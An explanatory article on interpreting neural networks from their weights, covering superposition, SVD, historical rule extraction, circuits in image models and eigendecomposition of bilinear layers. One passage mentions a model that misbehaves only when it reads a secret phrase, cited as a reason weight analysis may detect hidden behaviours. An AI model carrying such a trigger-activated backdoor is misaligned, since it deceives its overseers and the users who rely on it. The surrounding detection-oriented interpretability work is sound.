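# Interpreting deep networks from their weights: the single-layer limit and the use of sparse dictionary learning to get past it

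## What it means to read a network from its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights so that the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a picture or predicting the next word of a text. The weights stay fixed after training, and together with the rule for combining them with an input, they fully specify the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned, and one way to do this is to study its weights.

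The other way is to run the network and study its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Activations change with every input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. The weights are worth studying because, like a program, they are a finite description of what happens on all inputs, even if the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Nobody can test a network on more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, since the space of inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

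### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Networks compute in layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and applies a nonlinear function to each result:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The nonlinearity makes depth worthwhile. Without it, two layers would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, a single layer with a different matrix. The biases matter less here, because one can append a constant 1 to the input and treat b as one more column of W.

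Most language models today use the transformer architecture, which has two kinds of layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position in the text at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are its neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions and consists of several heads. In each head, one pair of matrices determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and another pair separately determines what it copies from them.

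The two sorts of layer alternate, and they pass information through the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each position. Each list starts as an encoding of the token (a word or a piece of one) at that position. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its own output. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the stream does no processing, so multiplying any layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the direct connection between the two.

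The simplest case is a transformer with no layers. It multiplies each token by an embedding matrix W_E and then by the unembedding matrix W_U. The product W_U W_E is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry measures how strongly one token predicts another as the next token. In larger models, this product is one term among many, and it tends to hold pairs that grammatical rules wouldn't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

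### Why one matrix is readable and the next one is not

That table is readable because both of its sides have labels. A smaller made-up case makes the point better. Suppose a classifier scores a piece of fruit as an apple or a banana from three measurements, each taken relative to the average fruit, and picks the higher score:

| | redness | length | sweetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 2 | −2 | 1 |
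| banana | −2 | 2 | 1 |

One extra unit of redness adds 2 to the apple score and subtracts 2 from the banana score. Length does the reverse. Sweetness adds the same amount to both, so it never affects the classification. We can tell this without classifying any fruit, because the difference between the two scores is always 4 × redness − 4 × length. We can also predict from the weights that changing the −2 under redness in the banana row to 0 would stop redness from lowering the banana score and leave all apple scores unchanged.

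Now suppose the same six numbers sit one layer deeper:

| | hidden unit 1 | hidden unit 2 | hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| banana | −2 | 2 | 1 |

The arithmetic still holds, and hidden unit 3 still never changes the classification, but we can no longer learn anything about fruit from that. Hidden unit 3 might track sweetness, the background of the photograph, or some mixture with no name, and we can't tell which from the table. Olah illustrates the problem with a line of code, y = x + 5, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are.

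Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, make the same observation about real image classifiers. Every weight can be inspected, but it is hard to tell what the values represent. Researchers often publish pictures of first-layer weights, which connect directly to the red, green and blue channels of the image, but rarely publish pictures of weights in later layers.

### Features, bases and superposition

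One remedy is to work out what each hidden unit represents and label its column accordingly. This sometimes works, but a single unit is often the wrong thing to label.

The activations of a layer with n units are a point in an n-dimensional space. A basis is a choice of axes for that space, and the units are one such choice. A feature is a direction in the space that stands for something a person can name, and it need not lie along any axis. (Definitions differ. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, prefer to count as a feature any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which leaves room for features that no human understands.)

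There is no reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with its axes, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to compensate, without changing the model's behaviour. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with the neuron axes. These axes are therefore called a privileged basis. Even so, many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

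One explanation is superposition: the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions form a triangle, 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

We detect a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU removes them, so recovery is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right two features but at half their true strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is present. The scheme therefore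 works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each occurs independently on one input in twenty, two or more coincide on fewer than one input in a hundred. By the measure that Elhage, Hume and colleagues use, each feature in the triangle gets two thirds of a dimension.

"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that a network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions without anyone designing the arrangement. A tiny network was trained to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had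 dimensions. These experiments used synthetic data and very small networks, and the paper says it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

Missing labels are one problem for someone reading weights, and superposition adds another. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes feature 1 as its intended input and so has weights (1, 0). The same weights give features 2 and 3 an influence of −0.5 each. A table of feature-to-neuron weights would show two features inhibiting the neuron, though they may be unrelated to what it computes. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats these by-products as a main obstacle to reading weights directly, one that would remain even if every feature had been correctly identified.

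### Finding a matrix's main directions

Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, so a reader needs some way to find the parts that matter most. The standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the amount of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by a non-negative strength σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The sum of the k strongest pieces approximates W at least as well as any other sum of k such pieces.

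SVD splits the fruit table into two pieces. The stronger (σ = 4) takes redness minus length as its input and pushes the apple and banana scores in opposite directions. The weaker (σ ≈ 1.4) takes sweetness as its input and raises both scores. Together, the two pieces are a fair summary of the classifier, and in this example SVD produced that summary without human guidance.

Eigendecomposition is the counterpart for a symmetric square matrix Q:

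Q = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Such matrices arise when an output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, written xᵀQx. In the new directions the cross-terms vanish and the output becomes λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …, where each λ may be positive or negative. For instance, the product of two inputs a and b becomes ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) use this in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* to analyse bilinear layers, a kind of MLP layer whose outputs have exactly this quadratic form.

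Neither tool measures meaning. Even a matrix of random numbers has a strongest direction, so *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of language models with those expected by chance. In three language-model architectures, the matrices that form attention queries departed further from chance than those that form attention outputs. A matrix can depart from chance without its directions representing anything we can name. *Traveling Words* (2023) matched the singular vectors of a transformer's attention heads against its vocabulary. No head showed an interpretable pattern at layer 0, only one did at layer 5, and most did at layer 11, including one largely about jobs and industries. A plausible reason is that layer 11 is close to the output, where directions correspond to tokens, though the result does not prove this.

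SVD fails more completely under superposition. If the triangle's three directions are the columns of a 2-by-3 matrix, the matrix's two singular values are equal. Any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane is then an equally correct answer, and no such pair can include more than one of the three features.

### Two meanings of "weight-based"

People use "weight-based" to describe either an analysis that tries to explain the weights, possibly with the help of data, or one that uses no data at all.

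*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is weight-based in the first sense only. It takes transformers in which most weights are zero, has a language model propose a short description of when each remaining weight should be active, and checks that description on text not used to produce it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) likewise split a model's weights into components, but find them by testing which ones the model can do without on particular inputs.

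*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) fits the stricter sense. It applies SVD to the attention weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and describes the method as data-free. A study by Kamoda and colleagues, cited in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), also fits. It examined the first attention layer of GPT-2 small without running the model.

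Some work relies only partly on weights. Pearce and colleagues decompose their image classifiers without using inputs. For language models, they first need meaningful directions at the layer's output, which they get from sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn feature directions from activations. The decomposition itself uses only weights, but the feature labels come from a dataset. Similarly, the WeightLens method in *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes features from weights alone, but those features belong to transcoders, which are networks trained on another model's activations.

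The broad sense is more useful, because a strict ban on data would limit the subject to matrices whose inputs and outputs we can already interpret, such as pixels or tokens. But anyone making a weight-based claim in this sense needs to specify where they used data, because the claim may fail on inputs unlike that data.

### What researchers hope to gain

Researchers first hope that reading the weights will support claims that hold beyond the test data. *Weight Oracles* (2026) notes that activation-based methods cannot detect hidden behaviours unless the investigator knows which inputs to probe. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase, its activations on a million ordinary texts may show no sign of this, but whatever produces the behaviour must be somewhere in the weights. Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could plausibly even prove bounds on a layer's outputs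 by measuring how much of the weights an explanation leaves out.

Nonlinearities limit how far this hope extends. The claim about sweetness held for every possible fruit because there was no nonlinearity between the measurements and the scores. In a deeper network, a weight is still the same number on every input, but it describes only the direct effect of one unit on the next. If the next unit is a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero on some input, the weight doesn't affect the network's output on that input. So a reading of one matrix can be valid on every input and still reveal little about what the whole network will do.

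The second hope is to make edits with predictable effects, as when changing one entry in the fruit table changed one behaviour of the classifier. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explanations built from activations make this hard, because they describe a simpler stand-in function and don't clearly show which weights to change. In one demonstration, they edited a single component of a 67-million-parameter language model by hand to change how it predicts emoticons. They call this a proof of concept and leave edits that avoid side effects on other behaviour to future work.

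## How networks were read from their weights before dictionary learning

Researchers were interpreting networks from their weights decades before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. They always needed labels for whatever the weights connected, and their methods differ mainly in where those labels came from.

### A family tree in the weights

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. Together the trees contained 104 facts about relationships, such as who Colin's two aunts are. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to turn on the output for every correct relative.

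Each person and each relationship had its own input unit, so the input did not encode that Colin was young or English. The 24 person inputs fed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship inputs fed another six. Two more hidden layers combined the results and fed 24 output units, one per person.

Hinton drew the 24 weights into each of the six person units as a grid of rectangles. White rectangles were positive weights, black ones were negative, and larger ones had greater magnitude. The English people were in the top row, with their Italian counterparts directly below. Since each weight belonged to a named person, he could see which people had similar weights and look for what they had in common. Unit 1 mostly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 tracked generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level, and unit 6 tracked the branch of the family. The training data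 did not label people with any of these properties.

None of the six units encoded a person's sex. The first person's sex is redundant because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units did nothing except predict the sex of the answer.

Most of the person units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian counterpart had very similar codes. This suggests that the network reused what it learned about one tree for the other, and so should generalize to facts it had never seen. In two training runs, each with four facts held back, it got four right in one and three in the other, which is encouraging, though eight answers is a small sample.

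To make the weights easier to read, Hinton also shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, a technique known as weight decay. Weights that did little to reduce the error shrank towards zero, and the size of the others indicated how useful they were. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so two weights of w/2 incur half the penalty of one weight of w. As a side effect, the network sometimes split one function between two nearly identical units, which a careless reader could count as two separate features.

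The published drawings show only the weights that touch the inputs. He expected units further in to encode small inferences, for example that the husband of an old person is old, but he did not show the weights of any such unit. Those weights would have come from hidden units, so to label them correctly he would first have had to name the hidden units correctly.

### Turning weights into rules

Researchers in the late 1980s and early 1990s often wanted a list of if-then rules that an expert could check, which would be more explicit than a drawing. Rule extraction relies on the simplifying assumption that every unit is almost fully on (1) or almost fully off (0), so that each unit amounts to a logical statement about its inputs.

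Take a unit with three inputs, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −3. Its total input is 2 × (number of inputs that are on) − 3:

| inputs on | total | unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | off |
| 1 | −1 | off |
| 2 | 1 | on |
| 3 | 3 | on |

The unit means "at least two of the three". This is an M-of-N rule, with M = 2 and N = 3.

The simplification can fail even here. Networks of that period usually used the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−total), which converts totals of 1 and −1 into activations of about 0.73 and 0.27, neither of which is close to fully on or off. If the function is five times steeper, the activations become 0.993 and 0.007, and the rule is a good description.

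An obvious way to extract rules is to search for every set of inputs that is enough to switch a unit on. For the unit above, the search returns three rules: A and B, A and C, B and C. A "3 of 7" unit needs 35. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for a single output of a medical network, even after limiting each rule to four conditions. Saito and Nakano had no names for the hidden units, so their rules had to link inputs directly to outputs.

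Towell and Shavlik looked for M-of-N rules directly, in six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight, merging groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Delete groups that never affect whether the unit is on, partly by arithmetic and partly by checking the training examples.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, with a steeper activation function.
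5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule to "M of these N" where possible.

One example has seven links, four with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average weight of 6.1. One large link plus all four small ones adds up to 10.5, and two large links add up to 12.2. If the threshold is between these values, the small links can't affect the outcome, and the rule is that at least two of the three large links must be active.

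In one approach, hidden units had names because researchers built the network from rules. They started with what biologists believed about a problem, turned each rule into a unit with large weights on its conditions, added weak links for everything else, and then trained the network on examples. They assumed that each unit kept roughly the same meaning after training. They found that this was usually true, but listed large shifts in meaning among the method's limitations.

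One test was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The network had 228 inputs and about 3,000 links. It was reduced to nine M-of-N rules, whereas the exhaustive-style search produced 322. The nine rules also showed that the network had learned to ignore the conditions describing the twist of the DNA helix, which the original rules had included.

On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% of the time for a second DNA problem. But when the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time. These mistakes were too few to affect the overall figures much, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants to know why the network fails, because in those cases the rules usually describe a different, better classifier.

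The rules did better than the network on unseen examples of the second problem. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. Extraction therefore produced a better classifier but deleted part of what the network was doing, which is a drawback for anyone trying to understand the network.

### Methods that leave the hidden units unnamed

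By the mid-1990s, researchers had developed enough of these techniques to need a classification. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) distinguished decompositional methods, which extract rules from each unit and then combine them, from pedagogical methods, which treat the network as a black box and look for rules connecting its inputs to its outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two.

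Pedagogical methods have an advantage when nobody can say what each hidden unit represents. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), Thrun objected that unit-by-unit extraction only suits networks with special structure, such as sparse connections and on-off activations. An ordinary network spreads its representation over many units, and a single hidden unit typically doesn't stand for any clear logical entity. Networks could be trained differently to avoid this, but unit-by-unit extraction would still not apply to most of the networks people were using.

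His alternative was to guess a rule about the whole network and try to prove it by contradiction. To test "if A and B are on, the unit is on" for the two-of-three unit above, the method sets A and B to 1, lets C be anything between 0 and 1, and supposes that the unit's total is zero or less. But the total is 2 + 2 + 2C − 3, which is at least 1, so the rule holds for every value of C, including values that appear in no dataset. For a larger network, the method assigns a range to every unit and repeatedly narrows the ranges by passing the constraints forwards and backwards through the weights. If any range becomes empty, the rule is proven.

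Thrun applied this to a network that predicted a robot arm's position from its joint angles. He wanted to find which joint settings the network treated as safe, meaning that the arm would not hit the table. One rule required only that the second joint be at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, and it covered 17.1% of all settings. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, the rules became very specific, and 10,000 rules covered only 84.4% of all settings.

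Reviewers have classed this method as pedagogical, although it isn't a black-box method in the ordinary sense because its proofs use the network's weights. It doesn't interpret the hidden units. The resulting rules are guaranteed to be true of the network, a guarantee the M-of-N rules lacked, but they don't reveal the steps by which the network reaches its answer. The method can also miss true rules because it handles each layer of weights separately, which makes its ranges wider than necessary. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rule sets would exist for arbitrary networks.

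### First-layer filters and what to do after them

The first-layer weights of an image network are already labelled, because each one belongs to a particular pixel position and colour. Most of these networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small block of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A first-layer filter that covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours has 147 weights, which can be drawn as a small picture. In well-trained networks, many of these pictures show edges at various angles or blobs of contrasting colour.

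Drawing a filter's weights as an image also shows the pattern that the filter responds to most. Before any nonlinearity, the filter's response is the sum of each weight times the matching pixel value. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that gives the largest response is proportional to the weights.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used pictures like these to improve a leading image classifier. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they drew its first-layer filters and saw very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. They made the filters smaller and moved them across the image in shorter steps, and the network classified images more accurately.

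The second layer's inputs are the outputs of the first-layer filters, not pixel colours. A second-layer filter that receives 64 of these outputs and covers 3 by 3 positions has 576 weights, which can still be drawn as 64 small grey squares. Lecture slides for Georgia Tech's deep learning course *CS 4803 / 7643* note that this is possible for higher layers but "not that interesting". Zeiler and Fergus observed that most visualisation had stopped at the first layer.

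*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) compared several ways to visualize units beyond the first layer. One method used the weights directly, drawing a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of the first-layer filters that feed it. This is easy, but it ignores the nonlinearity between the layers and requires choosing how many filters to include.

Another was activation maximisation, which became the basis of much later work. Instead of drawing the weights of a unit, one searches for an image that makes the unit respond strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, writes the problem as

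x* = arg max a(θ, x)

where a is the activation of the chosen unit, θ stands for the fixed parameters of the network and x is the image. The search usually starts from some initial image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, and takes many small steps in the direction that increases it. For a first-layer filter, with the sum of squares held fixed, the answer is just the picture of the filter's weights. So activation maximisation extends the first-layer picture to units that have no pixel weights of their own.

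Searching for an image that strongly activates a neuron needs no dataset, but the image depends on more than the network. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new forms of regularisation, which are extra constraints on the search, because earlier versions had produced less recognisable images. The constraints made the images clearer, but the images look natural partly because the constraints favour natural-looking ones, so it would be risky to name a neuron from such an image alone.

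Zeiler and Fergus instead found the real photographs that activated a unit most strongly, then passed that activation alone backwards through the network's filters to show which parts of each photograph had caused it. Units in the middle layers responded to textures, and units in later layers responded to things like dog faces or whole objects. This method gives a label for a unit but doesn't explain how the unit's weights combine the previous layer's outputs to detect a dog face.

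### Naming the neurons, then reading between them

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined two methods in *Zoom In*, the first of a series of articles on circuits in the online journal Distill. They used activations and optimised images to name neurons, then read the weights between the named neurons. Most of the work was on InceptionV1, a Google image classifier with several million parameters.

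In a convolutional network, a neuron is a filter applied across the whole image, and the weights from one neuron to another form a small grid. Each entry gives the effect of the earlier neuron at one nearby position on the later neuron. For example, the weights from a window detector to a car detector are positive mainly near the top of the grid, and the weights from a wheel detector are positive mainly near the bottom. The car detector therefore responds to windows above wheels, provided that the earlier neurons have been correctly identified as window and wheel detectors.

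*Visualizing Weights* turned this into a general procedure. Voss and colleagues put an optimised image of each neuron beside its weights, so that readers didn't have to remember what each numbered neuron represented. For pairs of neurons with another layer in between, they multiplied the two sets of weights together and displayed the product. This product only approximates the first neuron's effect on the second, because it leaves out the nonlinearity between them.

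Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) took the approach furthest in *Curve Circuits*. Several neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curved lines, each to a different orientation. The team traced how the network builds these neurons from the pixels up, through several layers and more than 50,000 parameters. They concluded that the algorithm can be described in a few sentences. The first layer detects small edges. Later layers join these into lines, and then into lines and slight curves. A curve detector adds up the lines and slight curves that lie along its own curve, and those with the wrong orientation inhibit it. Many of the neurons are approximately rotated copies of each other, so one can read a single member of a family and check that the others follow the same pattern. This repetition is probably what made such a short summary of so many weights possible.

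They checked the names and the weights separately. In an earlier article on the curve detectors, they checked the names using photographs and artificial curves as well as optimised images. They sorted the photographs by hand according to whether each contained the right curve, and varied the angle and bend of the artificial curves to see when each neuron responded.

To test their description of the weights, the researchers wrote a program that used it to set the weights of an empty network, without training the network on any images. The resulting neurons responded to curves much as the trained ones did. This is a stronger test than judging whether the description sounds plausible, because any missing step would probably have stopped the handmade version from working.

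A working copy doesn't prove that InceptionV1 detects curves the same way, since a programmer could write a curve detector without looking at the network. The case also depends on the handmade weights resembling the trained ones. Even then, the trained weights may do things that the copy leaves out.

The curve circuit was also a favourable choice because it is close to the pixels, where edges and lines have obvious names, and makes up around one percent of the network's parameters or less. Nobody in the series read all of InceptionV1 this way.

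### Neurons with several meanings

The procedure requires a single label for the neuron at each end of a weight, but many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several different things. *Zoom In* describes one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues considered such polysemantic neurons a major challenge for the circuits approach.

Suppose this neuron has a positive weight to a later neuron that responds to both dogs and cars. The weight may be there because car fronts are evidence for cars. If so, cat faces will also excite the later neuron, and the network may need an inhibitory weight from elsewhere to cancel the effect. Pairing each meaning of the first neuron with each meaning of the later one gives six combinations. The same weight applies to all six, so we can't tell from the weight alone which ones the network relies on.

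Better labelling doesn't solve the problem of neurons with several meanings. Someone who looks only at the few photographs that excite a neuron most may miss its second meaning, and looking at more photographs will correct that mistake. But the corrected label is "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs", which makes the weights harder to read than the wrong label did.

The car detector seems to respond only to cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* suggests that this saves neurons, because dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place and one neuron can therefore serve both without much confusion. This is called superposition. If this explanation is right, polysemantic neurons are a normal result of training. Thrun had raised a similar concern in 1994, when he argued that single hidden units were the wrong place to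 look for logical entities.

Work on language models partly got around the difficulty, for example by studying attention circuits in small transformers or interpreting neurons through the vocabulary. But most researchers stopped treating the neuron as the unit to interpret and began to learn feature directions from activations, mainly with sparse autoencoders. Pearce and colleagues point out that this moved attention away from the weights. The learned directions describe which features are present, but not how the network computes them.

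## How to read a single layer

One way to interpret a network from its weights is to study one layer at a time. How much we can learn this way depends on the layer's nonlinearity and on whether we already have labels for its inputs or outputs. Bilinear layers are the easiest case because we can rewrite them exactly. We can only partly interpret the MLP layers in most language models.

### From two matrices to a table of pairs

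Many current language models use gated MLP layers. A gated layer multiplies its input x by two matrices, W and V, and applies a nonlinearity to one of the results. It then multiplies the two lists together entry by entry and passes the product through a third matrix. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinearity, which costs it little in performance:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row of W, which we can call w, and one row of V, which we can call v. Its activation is

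(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The matrix wvᵀ is the unit's interaction matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product of inputs i and j, so the matrix shows how every pair of inputs jointly affects the unit. A ReLU neuron has no such matrix, because the effect of any two inputs depends on whether the others make the neuron inactive.

Usually we care about an output of the layer, such as the score for one class, more than about a hidden unit. If hidden unit a contributes to that output with weight c_a, the output's interaction matrix is the weighted sum of the units' matrices:

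Q = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

The output is then xᵀQx.

Nearly half of the information in Q is redundant. The entries Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output. More generally, Q is the sum of a symmetric part ½(Q + Qᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ). Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its transpose, xᵀAᵀx. But Aᵀ = −A, so xᵀAx = −xᵀAx, which means it must be zero. We can therefore drop A without changing the output on any input.

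The symmetric part has an eigendecomposition with real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. Writing the eigenvectors as e₁, e₂ and so on, since v is already in use, we get

output = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

A direction with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. The input's component along each eigenvector is squared, so an eigenvector and its opposite have the same effect, and the choice of sign is arbitrary. These properties hold for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

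Appending a constant 1 to the input, as before, accounts for biases. Pairing this constant with another input gives a linear term, which the layer otherwise lacks.

### The smallest case

In a layer with two inputs and one hidden unit, where w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the unit computes x₁x₂. Its interaction matrix has a 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. The symmetric version has 0.5 in both off-diagonal entries and 0 on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are +0.5, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −0.5, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2.

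| x₁ | x₂ | positive term | negative term | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An AND gate appears as a pair of large eigenvalues with similar sizes and opposite signs, each contributing one term to the output. Either input alone activates both terms equally, and they cancel. When both inputs are present, the negative term vanishes and the positive one remains. Pearce and colleagues found such a pair, 0.62 and −0.66, in a small language model, for an output that required both a negation such as "not" and a word with negative sentiment.

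The signature is easy to misread. Neither eigenvector is one of the two inputs, so someone who labelled the eigenvectors separately would miss the AND. The gate works only if the inputs can't be negative, because x₁ = x₂ = −1 also gives an output of 1. A positive eigenvalue on (1, −1) alone gives a different gate, exclusive or, which responds to either input but not to both.

### Which method to use

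Pearce and colleagues describe three ways to proceed, depending on what already has a label.

| Labels available | Method | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| inputs and outputs | rewrite the interaction matrices in terms of the labelled features | the effect of each pair of input features on each output feature |
| outputs only | eigendecomposition of each output's interaction matrix | a ranked list of input directions for each output |
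| neither | SVD of all the interaction matrices together | a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

When a layer's input and output features are already labeled, there are no directions left to find. The interaction between input features f and g is fᵀQg, and it contributes only on inputs where both features are active.

When the outputs have no labels, one can flatten each output's interaction matrix into a row, stack the rows and apply SVD. Each piece pairs a direction in the output with an interaction matrix, which one can break into eigenvectors. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the strongest piece separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, especially 5. The second sorted digits mainly by the slant of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues didn't find this method much more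 interpretable than analyzing each digit separately, which makes sense when there are only ten outputs and all have names.

### Digits and clothing

Their main tests used the second method on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains similar images of clothing. The network multiplies the pixels by an embedding matrix, passes the result through one bilinear layer, and multiplies that layer's output by a final matrix to get a score for each class. Each of the network's outputs therefore corresponds to a class, and the embedding matrix converts each eigenvector into a picture.

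The strongest positive eigenvectors for the digits mostly look like pen strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the first two respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but generally respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. For images of clothing, the eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

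Each digit in this network has 512 eigenvalues, and only a small fraction are far from zero. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. So for this network, a hundred eigenvector pictures account for nearly all of the accuracy, though not necessarily for every mistake.

The eigenvectors are also similar from one training run to the next. Pearce and colleagues trained networks of the same size from different starting points and compared their top eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages fell between 0.8 and 0.9 and were higher for larger networks. The pictures are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single run.

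Some of the classifier's decisions make sense only if one includes the negative eigenvectors. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors for 5 lowered the score for 5 much less than those for 6 and 8 lowered their scores. The network misclassified a 2 as a 7 because the digit's fairly straight top stroke and steep diagonal matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than the curvier eigenvectors for 2.

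### Recovering a known rule

A picture of a pen stroke is hard to verify as an explanation when nobody knows the correct one. Pearce and colleagues therefore used a task from a 2023 challenge by Stephen Casper, who knew the hidden rule. A network labelled MNIST images "true" if they closely resembled either one particular image of a 1 or its negative (the same image with light and dark swapped), and "false" otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had worked out the rule for the original network, but they needed several methods, the dataset and a hint.

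The eigendecomposition doesn't work on the original network's architecture, so the team trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The main eigenvector was a picture of the target image. An input like the target matches the eigenvector's positive region, an input like the target's negative matches its negative region, and squaring makes both count as matches. A learned bias set the threshold. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training set, and they disappeared with more regularisation.

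This is a good result because the weights alone were enough to recover the rule. But the test was about as favourable to a bilinear layer as one could design. The rule, "like this image or like its opposite", nearly describes a squared dot product, and a rule that needed several steps would not have shown up as one eigenvector.

### Seeing overfitting

A network overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't help on new ones. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which digits almost never reach. A few unusual training images probably explain these weights. This overfitting barely shows in accuracy figures. In the workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues, adding random noise during training removed the edge weights but raised accuracy only from 98.05% to 98.34%.

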